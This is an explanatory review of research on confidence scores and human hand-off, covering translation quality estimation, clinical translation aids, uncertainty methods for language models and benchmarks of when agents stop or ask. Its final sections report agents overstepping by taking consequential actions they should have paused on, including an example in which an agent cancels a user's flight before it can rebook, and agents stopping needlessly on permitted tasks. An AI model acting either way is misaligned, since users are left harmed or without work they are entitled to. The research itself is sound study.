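A professional translator who receives a machine translation has to decide whether to correct it or start again. In *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation*, Turchi, Negri and Federico (2015) tested whether a label could speed up that decision. Four translators worked on an English computing manual, producing 847 segments of Italian. Each translator had a separate estimator, trained on that person's earlier corrections, which predicted whether correcting a segment or translating it afresh would be faster. Half the segments had a coloured label showing the prediction, green for correcting and red for starting again, and the other half had a grey label. The coloured labels were right about 80% of the time.

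The average time fell from 9.6 to 8.1 seconds per word with coloured labels, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Turchi and colleagues then adjusted for each translator's usual speed and counted which condition was faster for each segment. Translation was faster with the coloured labels in 51.7% of these comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage.

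The labels clearly helped only with sentences of 6 to 20 words whose translation needed some correction. When the necessary edits came to 20% to 50% of the words, translators saved 0.66 seconds per word, or about 10 seconds on a 15-word sentence. A nearly perfect translation probably doesn't need a label, since a translator can see at a glance that it is worth keeping. On sentences of more than 20 words, translators were usually a little slower with coloured labels, though not significantly. These subgroup results call for some caution, because Turchi and colleagues compared three sentence lengths at ten levels of quality, and with that many comparisons a few can look significant by chance.

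More accurate labels would not have changed much. Even when every segment with a wrong label was excluded, the coloured labels won at most about 56% of the comparisons. Translators also showed no sign of becoming careless when they saw green labels, since they made almost the same number of edits in both conditions.

Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, found a more consistent benefit for student translators working from English into Chinese. Scores for whole sentences significantly reduced editing time, and the effect did not vary significantly with the students' experience or between medium- and high-quality translations. The students also used the scores to confirm their own judgement, but interviews suggested that inaccurate scores could hinder them. Liu and colleagues call the study preliminary.

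### Highlights based on other translators' corrections

Both studies used imperfect estimators, so a better one might help more. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with highlights based on human corrections. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, machine-translated from English into Italian and Dutch. For each language, three professional translators corrected the translations, and the researchers highlighted the words that at least two of them had changed.

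Another 12 professionals per language then corrected the same translations. Three worked without highlights, three had the human-made ones, and three had highlights from XCOMET, an estimator trained on human error annotations. The last three had highlights based on how much the translation system's word probabilities varied with dropout on.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator than on the highlighting condition. Sarti and colleagues also compared the translators' speed with highlights to their speed on a later set of texts without them. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical text, taking up to twice as long, but two-thirds were faster on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. This may be because highlighted medical terms led to slow terminology checks, while highlighted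 style errors in posts were quick to fix. The comparison is rough because the later texts were different and much shorter.

The table shows how much of the text translators changed, and how much of the highlighted text:

| Highlights | Italian: all text | Italian: highlighted text | Dutch: all text | Dutch: highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | 14% | – |
| Human-made | 12% | 37% | 10% | 26% |
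| XCOMET | 16% | 28% | 9% | 24% |
| Dropout | 13% | 25% | 11% | 20% |

Translators left most of the highlighted text unchanged, even when the highlights were based on other professionals' corrections. This is partly because the figures are character counts, and correcting a word may change only its ending.

In Italian, translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without. In Dutch, they changed about a third less than those without and concentrated on the highlighted words, which could mean they trusted the other words too much. Sarti and colleagues suggest a cultural difference between the two groups. But each condition had only three people, so the habits of individual translators seem at least as likely an explanation.

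Independent raters found that editing greatly improved the translations in every condition, and overall quality scores differed little between conditions. A count of the remaining errors showed a clearer benefit from human-made highlights in Italian and a weaker one in Dutch. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing negation in a sentence that began "No significant differences were found". Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. This is encouraging because these are the errors an operator most needs to catch, but the result is based on only 13 errors.

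The translators mostly did not notice this benefit. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one of the six who had human-made highlights said the highlights made the work faster and easier. Human-made highlights are about as good as an estimator's could get, so their modest effect suggests that accuracy is not the main obstacle. These translators had to read every sentence anyway, so highlights could save them little time.

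The study also shows the danger of using an estimator to judge the reviewers. XCOMET's scores showed no improvement in the medical translations after editing, although human raters saw large improvements. A company that relied on those scores might have concluded that it didn't need its medical translators.

### Skipping the translator

To save more time, a company has to let some translations go out without any human editing. Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues (2021), in *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow*, studied a "quality gate" that sends a translation to a person only if its score is below a threshold. They used 966 sentences from consumer complaints to a European public body, whose staff needed to understand the main message. Professional translators corrected every machine translation, and other professionals judged whether each version was acceptable.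 From these data, the researchers calculated the results at each threshold:

| People edit translations scored below | Dutch: edited | Dutch: acceptable | French: edited | French: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (everything) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 84% | 81% | 91% |
| 0.85 | 22% | 67% | 61% | 84% |
| (nothing) | 0% | 54% | 0% | 50% |

They conclude that the gate can achieve about the same quality as editing everything. For the complaints, this was true only at a threshold of 0.95, which saved about 3% of the editing time. For French, a threshold of 0.90 is a reasonable compromise, cutting editing time by 27% and the share of acceptable sentences by three percentage points. It would have been a bad choice for Dutch, where about a third of the translations that skipped editing were unacceptable.

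The gate did better on about a hundred sentences from the public body's website, where translations had to be good enough to publish. In Dutch, a threshold of 0.95 saved a quarter of the editing time with no loss of quality. But 91% of the machine translations were already acceptable, so there were few errors to find. In French, raters accepted 86% of the machine translations and only 81% of the corrected ones. Alva-Manchego and colleagues suspect that this happened because the raters disagreed with one another, not because the translators made the text worse. If so, the ratings are too noisy to set a precise threshold for French.

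They also repeated the calculation with perfect scores derived from the translators' actual corrections. This gate would have sent 86% of the Dutch complaints to a person, because translators had changed that many. But raters found 54% acceptable without any changes, so translators had changed at least 40% of all the sentences unnecessarily. An estimator trained on corrections also learns to predict these unnecessary changes. A perfect predictor of acceptability would have sent only 46% of the sentences to a person. For deciding which sentences need a person, predicting acceptability could therefore save more work than predicting corrections more accurately.

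### Thresholds on a commercial platform

Tamchyna (2021), in *Deploying MT Quality Estimation on a large scale*, describes the estimator at Memsource, a commercial translation platform now called Phrase. The estimator processed about 10 million segments a month in more than 130 language pairs and put each into one of four categories: 100 (perfect), 99 (near perfect), 75 (high quality) or 0 (low quality). Customers could use the categories to predict savings before a job began, and translators could use them to decide whether to correct a translation or start again. High-quality translations could skip human editing.

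The categories could also help to calculate translators' pay, so an overconfident score could hurt translators too. If the platform puts a bad translation in the 99 category and pays accordingly, the translator has to do more work than the fee covers.

The current version gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. According to Phrase, project managers can set their own threshold, and the platform automatically confirms segments that score above it, so nobody has to review them. A dashboard helps managers find a threshold that balances cost savings against quality. According to Phrase's *Project Management* documentation, confirming a segment marks it as complete but lets translators change it, while locking it prevents any edits. If a translator notices a missing "not" in a locked segment, someone has to unlock the segment before the error can be corrected.

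Memsource trained its estimator on translators' corrections and updated its models every month. Segments that skip editing produce no corrections, so here too the customer needs to send a random sample of them to a translator.

Tamchyna also argues that no system can estimate exactly how much a translator will edit, because that depends on the translator's habits and on how much editing the customer will pay for.

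### Doctors who could not read the translation

Unlike translators, physicians who give patients written instructions in Chinese often can't check a doubtful sentence themselves. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues tested two aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. When they saw the same sentences again, 30 physicians also got a quality label and 35 got a back-translation, which is the Chinese text machine-translated back into English.

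The labels came from a COMET estimator whose scores range from −1 to 1. One bilingual physician had rated 125 translated sentences from simulated consultations, and the researchers used these ratings to set two thresholds, at 0.072 and 0.101. Three other bilingual physicians judged the 28 test translations:

| Label | Translations | Accurate | Moderate or greater clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
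| Meaning consistent with the source | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning kept | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning kept | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Only two of the nine dangerous translations got the lowest label. The other seven were labeled as keeping all or most of the meaning, but a translation that keeps most of the meaning can still be dangerous if it leaves out a dose.

Physicians still made better decisions overall with the labels. Mehandru and colleagues scored each decision by the physician's confidence, adding points if it was right and subtracting them if it was wrong. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels, on a scale where 100 means always right and fully confident. With back-translations it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. Physicians were better at recognising accurate translations with the labels, but better at recognising inaccurate ones with back-translations.

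That overall measure treats all 28 sentences as equally important. The results for some of the riskier ones look very different:

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with label | Right decision with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and three drugs to take | life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 53% | 94% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | high | 37% | 91% |
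| Drink fluids | moderate | 40% | 89% |
| Cause of fainting | moderate | 23% | 80% |

When physicians saw the labels, nearly half wrongly trusted a reassuring one and would have given a patient the faulty antibiotic instructions. A fifth would have ignored a correct warning and handed over the epilepsy translation, even though it had the lowest label.

Back-translation can also mislead. The machine can undo its own error when translating back into English, so the English looks fine while the Chinese is wrong, or it can add an error that the Chinese does not contain. For an instruction to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, only 31% of physicians made the right decision with back-translation, and 23% with the label.

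The researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences. In an earlier study they cite, about 8% of Chinese translations of discharge instructions posed a risk of significant harm, compared with nine of the 28 here. Accurate translations would therefore be more common with ordinary instructions, and the labels' advantage with them would matter more often. Whether that advantage would outweigh the missed errors depends on how much worse it is to give a patient a wrong dose than to call an interpreter unnecessarily. Physicians were asked afterwards how confident they would be using their aid in clinical work. They rated the labels 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6, although the labels missed more of the dangerous errors.

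### Showing the content instead of a verdict

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. The participants had to decide whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Ten were safe and ten needed a bilingual reviewer. Participants decided first without help and then with one of these aids:

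- **Highlights:** XCOMET's marks on suspect words in the Spanish text.
- **Explanation:** a short assessment of the translation by a language model.
- **Back-translation:** the Spanish text machine-translated into English.
- **Question table:** questions about the English text, with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation.

| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Wrong decision left unchanged |
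|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| Explanation | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Question table | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Guessing would have been right half the time. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved on people's first decisions. The highlights were on Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. When the estimator found no errors, the screen said that the AI had not detected any. That message invites the same trust in unflagged text that Vertanen and Kristensson saw with dictation.

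The two aids that let people compare the content did better than the two that gave a verdict. A back-translation or a question table lets people use what they already know about the subject, even if they don't know the language. An agent that asks a supervisor to approve a payment could similarly show the payee and the amount as well as a confidence score.

With the aids, people were still generally better at recognising safe translations than unsafe ones, and even with the question table, almost a quarter of all decisions were wrong. People's own impressions were also an unreliable guide to which aid worked. They rated the language model's explanations as just as helpful as the question table, although they abandoned a right decision more often after seeing the explanations than after seeing any other aid.

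## The same techniques applied to language-model answers

A language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so operators have the same difficulty telling them apart as they do with speech recognition and machine translation. Most confidence scores for these answers adapt the older methods. The main addition is stated confidence, in which an operator prompts the model to rate its confidence in an answer, which was not possible with a speech recogniser.

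Suppose a customer asks a shop's language model how long they have to return an item. The model can start its answer with "30" (probability 0.50), "Thirty" (0.25), "14" (0.125) or "Within" (0.125). After "30", it can continue with "days" (0.96) or "calendar" (0.04). It answers "30 days". The operator then has the model answer four more times, and each time the model chooses each word at random according to its probability. The new answers are "30 days", "Thirty days", "Within 30 days" and "14 days".

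### Scoring one answer in several ways

The score that needs the least computation is the product of the token probabilities, 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48. Translation researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.69 here. Entropy uses the probabilities p of all the possible next tokens, not only the chosen one. It is −Σ p × log₂ p, which is 0 if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Here it is 1.75 bits for the first word, close to the 2 bits of an even four-way split, and 0.24 bits for the second.

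These scores are too low because "Thirty" competes with "30", just as several good wordings of a translation compete with each other. Claim-conditioned probability corrects for this without extra samples. A small second model checks whether each alternative token would keep the meaning of the claim, contradict it, or do neither. The score is the total probability of the tokens that keep the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that keep or contradict it. "Thirty" keeps the meaning, "14" contradicts it, and "Within" alone does neither, so the first word scores 0.75/0.875 = 0.86. No alternative to "days" contradicts the claim, so "days" scores 1 and the whole answer also scores 0.86.

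The operator can compare the five answers by meaning. Only two have the same wording, but four mean 30 days, so the confidence is 0.80. This resembles adding up the recogniser's two alternatives for "fifty", which had different end times. But a lattice can hold a vast number of paths, while five samples give only a coarse estimate, in steps of 0.20.

Semantic entropy also reflects how the remaining answers are spread over different meanings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) converts it to a confidence score by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. For groups of four and one, that gives 1 − 0.72/2.32 = 0.69. If every wording formed its own group, the score would be 0.17.

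A trained head is a small network that uses the language model's internal values to estimate whether the answer is right, much like the confidence modules in speech recognition. Its score depends on its training examples and might be 0.55, for instance. The operator can also prompt the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which might be 95%. A related method prompts the model to judge whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

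| Score for "30 days" | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.48 |
| Typical probability per token | 0.69 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.86 |
| Share of samples with the same wording | 0.40 |
| Share of samples with the same meaning | 0.80 |
| Scaled semantic entropy | 0.69 |
| Trained head (assumed) | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence (assumed) | 0.95 |

No single threshold can suit all of these scores, so the operator has to recalibrate whichever one they use. Suppose that an answer has a stated confidence of 95% and that four of five samples agree on it. If 150 of 200 earlier answers with that stated confidence were right, the stated 0.95 becomes 0.75. If 170 of 200 earlier answers with that level of agreement were right, the agreement score of 0.80 becomes 0.85. With a cost of 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for a check, Chow's threshold is 0.80, so the answer would go to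 a person under the recalibrated stated confidence but not under the recalibrated agreement score. Both scores can be well calibrated on average, so the better choice is the one that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

None of these scores would help if the shop had cut the return period from 30 to 14 days after the model's training.

### Are extra samples worth the cost?

Some researchers regard token probabilities, which the model already computes when it generates an answer, as a strong baseline that methods needing more computation often fail to beat. Others think sampling or a trained head is worth the extra computation. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, point out that many studies compare new methods only with entropy and leave out the plain answer probability, which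 often does better.

They compared almost 30 methods by their prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. To compute it, they discarded the least confident outputs first, up to half of them, and tracked the average quality of the rest. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has 0, and a negative value means discarding at random would have been better. One of the methods, SAR, uses sampling and gives more weight to the words that matter for the meaning and to samples that resemble the others. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model.

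| Score | Trivia | Multiple choice | School maths | German–English translation | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Average token entropy | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
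| Probability of "True" | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.19 |

Scores that need little computation did well on question answering. Answer probability, claim-conditioned probability and SAR all had an average PRR of 0.48 across four question sets. Sampling was at a disadvantage on multiple-choice questions because the model computes the probability of a single-letter answer exactly, while a handful of samples gives only a rough estimate.

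Sampling methods clearly did better on summaries. The translation results depended on how the researchers measured quality. Token entropy beat every sampling method under COMET, the trained translation measure used in the table. Vashurin and colleagues also used AlignScore, which checks whether two texts agree in content. Under that measure, token entropy had a PRR of 0.15, while a score based on the average similarity between samples reached 0.29.

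Vashurin and colleagues recommend token probabilities for short answers and sampling for long ones. For outputs of one or two characters, the answer probability had a PRR of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the average similarity between samples. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the figures were 0.26 and 0.63. The long outputs came largely from different tasks than the short ones, so task rather than length may explain part of this contrast.

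Many companies offer their models only as a service that returns text, so an operator can't see the token probabilities. For one such model, GPT-4o-mini, the best method of asking it to state its confidence had a PRR of 0.44 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling method. Sampling did better on trivia (0.60 against 0.55) and on questions about conversations (0.36 against 0.28). With the smaller models, stated confidence was usually worse than sampling except on multiple choice.

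The cost of sampling matters less when the alternative is a human check. If an answer costs one cent to generate and a check costs two dollars, four extra samples per answer cover their cost if they save one check for every 50 answers. The extra samples may also keep the customer waiting, which could matter more to a shop than the four cents.

Vashurin and colleagues recommend recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to quality that never reverses the order of two answers. Sorting scores into bins can reverse the order, which is usually a drawback. But binning raised the PRR for the probability of "True" by 0.78 on the pooled test data, presumably because the original scores mostly ranked worse answers above better ones.

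### Correcting for length

Confidence scores that take little compute are weaker on long outputs, partly because of length itself. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 40-token answer 0.13. Averaging per token removes this difference but can introduce the opposite bias. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer outputs tended to get higher per-token confidence, even in translation, where quality depended little on length.

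The choice between the two can matter a great deal. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports a PRR of 0.74 for the answer probability and −0.40 for the per-token average on short answers to science questions. On long answers to medical questions, the answer probability scored 0.01 and the per-token average 0.35.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* corrects the bias by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from output length, and subtracting the prediction. If the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.05 per token, a 40-token translation with an uncertainty of 1.6 is 0.4 below its predicted 2.0, and a 10-token translation with 0.8 is 0.3 above its predicted 0.5. The long translation, which ranked as less safe on the raw scores, ranks as safer after the correction.

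The researchers tested the correction on translation into English from eight sets of texts, using COMET to measure quality. They compared the best raw score with the best corrected score for each model:

| Model | Average PRR, raw | Average PRR, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The correction raised the PRR of the answer probability by 0.09 on average but did not improve a sampling score based on shared wording. Sampling may therefore have done better in other comparisons partly because the probabilities were uncorrected. The correction needs no labels for translation, but for maths problems the operator needs labelled examples. Longer maths solutions are wrong more often, and the correction should keep the part of the trend that reflects this.

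### Trained heads on unfamiliar subjects

As in speech decoders, token probabilities stay high after an early mistake. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Gemma 7B which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. Its answer began with "Spanish", which had a low probability, but every later token was very probable, so the average made the wrong answer look reliable.

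Their remedy estimates the chance that each token is right, allowing for doubt about the one before it. Let r be the chance that the previous token was right, a the model's probability for the current token, and g the chance that the current token is right even if the previous one was wrong. The estimate is

a × r + g × (1 − r).

Suppose an earlier token has a probability r = 0.40 of being correct, and the next token has a probability a = 0.95 of being correct if the earlier one is right and g = 0.10 if it is wrong. The next token's overall probability of being correct is then 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.44, instead of 0.95. The language model does not supply g, so a small regression model learns it from examples, using the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

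*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a larger head to compute the whole score. The head has about 10 million parameters and uses the attention weights to the last few tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. To create the training data, the language model wrote texts about people in response to 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o then divided the texts into single claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported, for about $100. The head adds 5% to the running time, compared with 8.6% for claim-conditioned probability.

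They trained the head only on texts about people and tested it on seven other subjects. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting Mistral 7B's false claims.

| Subject | Random | Claim probability | Claim-conditioned probability | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
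| Books | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Average of all seven other subjects | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The head outperformed claim-conditioned probability by 0.16 on people and by about 0.17 on average on other topics. It also worked in other languages. A head trained on English texts from Gemma 2 9B scored 0.44 in German, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.58 in Russian, compared with 0.31, 0.44 and 0.49 for the best untrained method in each language.

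This is the best evidence that training can be worthwhile under distribution shift, but the shift was mild. The subject or language changed, but the task was still to describe something famous, and GPT-4o still supplied the labels. If GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in both sets of labels, learning that mistake would raise the head's score. The test also measured only ranking. In the texts about people, 29% of claims were false, compared with 10% in those about films, so a threshold or recalibration fitted on people could easily be wrong for films.

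Not all trained methods transfer this well. SAPLMA, an older detector that uses only the activations of the model's layers, did better than claim-conditioned probability on claims about people (0.54 against 0.50) but slightly worse on claims about inventions (0.35 against 0.38). Shelmanov and colleagues found that heads using such activations quickly overfitted, they think because activations contain a lot of subject-specific information. In speech recognition, too, a conventional confidence module did worse than the raw probabilities on most unfamiliar recordings.

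The LM-Polygraph benchmark also tested scores that detect unfamiliar text by measuring how far an output's internal representation is from those of training examples. Most of these scores ranked answers little better than chance. As with the unfamiliar Estonian sentences, unusual text is not necessarily wrong.

For long answers on new subjects, these results favour a trained head or sampling over raw probabilities. For short answers, an operator has little reason to use either before testing the answer probability. Several researchers worked on both the benchmark and the heads, so the two positions are less opposed than they may seem. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ranking of methods varied greatly between question sets, and that a weighted average of several scores, tuned on graded answers, usually beat each score alone.

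### Asking a model about its own translation

Stated confidence seems well suited to translation, because a model can give a word high confidence even when several synonyms would also be correct. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese by two open-weight models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. People had marked the errors in 534 test sentences per language for each model.

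The researchers asked each model for a list of doubtful passages, or for its confidence in every word or token, as a number or as a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They did so in a separate prompt that didn't tell the model that the translation was its own. These are some of the averages over the five languages:

| Score | Error detection (F1), Aya23 | Error detection (F1), Llama3-70B | Calibration error, Aya23 | Calibration error, Llama3-70B |
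|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All the methods found errors better than chance, but none was accurate enough to direct a reviewer. An F1 of 0.17 could mean, for example, that a method finds 17% of the errors and that only 17% of its alarms are right. Word labels were the best method for Llama3-70B but the worst, apart from random guessing, for Aya23, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

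Token entropy had the lowest calibration error for both models. When the stated scores were wrong, they tended to be too low. All the stated scores were multiples of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's word scores were multiples of 0.2, so an operator who wanted a threshold of 0.96 would have no scores between 0.9 and 1.

Stated and internal scores hardly agreed on which words were doubtful, with an average correlation of at most 0.17 for any method. The two kinds of score were about equally good at detecting errors, so combining them might work better than using either alone, as combining weak measures did in speech recognition.

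### What later training does to confidence

A language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare six open-weight models before and after this second stage. Accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points on average, but the calibration error of the answer probabilities rose from 6% to 22%. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the further training, and about 3 points came from the chat format. For the larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 81% to 83% and calibration error from 4% to 14%.

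The researchers also showed each model the same answer both as its own reply and as part of the user's message. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average for their "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked. An operator can reduce this overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it. The size of the benefit in ordinary use is less certain, because the researchers tested all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, and the model would not have chosen most of them itself.

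Training a model to reason before it answers can change how its confidence scores rank answers, as well as how well calibrated those scores are. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways and tested the results on competition maths. In fine-tuning, the model copied a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for right answers. In distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each token. The confidence score measured how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few next tokens.

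| Version | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUC shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. After reinforcement learning, the AUC was well below 0.5, so an operator who handed the low-confidence problems to people would have kept more of the ones the model failed. Once it had written out its solutions, however, this version had the most useful confidence of any version. Choosing the most confident solutions raised its accuracy by 5 points and lowered that of the other two trained versions by 5. Three of the four tests contain few problems, but the reversal before reasoning was also clear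 on the largest one, with an AUC of 0.26. An operator who replaces a model with a retrained version therefore has to test whether higher confidence still goes with correct answers before recalibrating the score.

*CALIBER*, a 2026 training method, has a model estimate its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first estimate should match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should match the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 0.6 before it starts. Afterwards, it should be higher for a sound solution and lower for a faulty one.

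Reinforcement learning can also reward accurate confidence directly, but it can reinforce only the scores a model produces. A model that almost always states 95% will rarely state 40%, so it has little chance to learn when 40% would be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds an earlier training stage with examples across the full range of confidence. The model learns suitable scores for both right and wrong answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones. On 16 sets of maths and general reasoning problems, this stage reduced calibration error and improved discrimination with five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

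## Tests of whether agents stop or ask

An agent can decide to hand over to a person without a confidence score or a threshold. At every step it chooses whether to call a tool, ask a question or refuse. Researchers can test that choice directly by checking the log to see, for example, whether the agent sent a payment, but they have to decide beforehand which tasks it should stop on.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

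*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair run in the same simulated environment, such as a travel-booking system, and differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools. In one version the agent should do the task, and in the other it should refuse or ask. Language models generated the pairs, and three reviewers rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 as well designed.

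There are eight kinds of reason to stop. The last column shows the share of pairs that 17 models got right on average.

| Reason to stop | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | A request for World Bank figures gives no year | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Finalize" could mean save or send | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Book the same cabin class and also a different one | 33% |
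| High stakes | Send $5,000,000 from a personal account | 36% |
| Missing tool | The agent has no tool for a required availability check | 67% |
| Tool failure | A required identity check returns a server error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | A location log has someone in two places 7 km apart within ten minutes | 28% |
| Risk found during the task | The file to analyse turns out to be confidential | 55% |

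An agent can spot the first five before it calls any tool. The other three emerge only during the task.

In about half the pairs, the task requires a call that changes something, such as one that deletes a file. The grading program checks the log for that call, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message declines the task. To pass the version in which it should stop, the agent must not make the call, and it must openly refuse or ask a question. In the other pairs, the task is only to report something, so only the final message is graded.

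The agent should act in one version of each pair and stop in the other, and a pair counts as right only if the agent passes both. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, because it fails one version of every pair. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability a passes both versions with probability a × (1 − a). That is 16% for an agent that acts 80% of the time, and at most 25%, when a = 0.5.

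### How the models did

The oldest model in the comparison, GPT-4o from 2024, got 33.0% of the pairs right. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, got 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but stopped on only 59.1% of those they should not have done.

How well models did tasks had little to do with whether they stopped when necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should complete and 65.4% of those where it should stop. If the two were unrelated, it would pass both versions in 0.905 × 0.654 = 59% of pairs, which is almost exactly its score. Most models were slightly less likely to pass one version of a pair if they passed the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone will not produce restraint. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because an agent passes a task by making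 the required calls, however well it does the rest. A model's caution therefore lowers its score on one version and raises it on the other.

Under Chow's rule, an agent should stop more readily when an error would do more harm. The models did not stop more readily on tasks that would have changed something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report.

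Some differences between models came from how readily they stopped rather than how well they told the two versions apart. Liu and colleagues added instructions never to guess missing details, replace a required tool or present unverified results as complete. Gemini 3 Flash then got 62.9% of pairs right, up from 40.1% and more than any model in the main comparison. It also stopped needlessly on 11.5% of the tasks it should have done, up from 5.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 already stopped often, and with the added instructions its needless stops rose from 18.8% to 40.7%. It got 51.2% of pairs right, down from 59.1%.

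The scores also depend on the test designers' view of when to stop. Every model examined accepted the location log with the 7 km jump, and the test counted this as a failure. But a car travelling at 42 km/h covers that distance in ten minutes, and some models suggested that the person was in transit. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in an airline test. The expected answer was to transfer the customer to a person, because the policy forbade changes to basic economy tickets. The policy did not mention cancelling the ticket and booking a new one, so an agent that did this may have been right.

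### Cancelling the flight first

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the booking, searches the next flight, finds no window seat and tells the user it could not rebook. The user is left with no outbound flight, even though the message is accurate and a confidence score attached to it could be perfectly calibrated.

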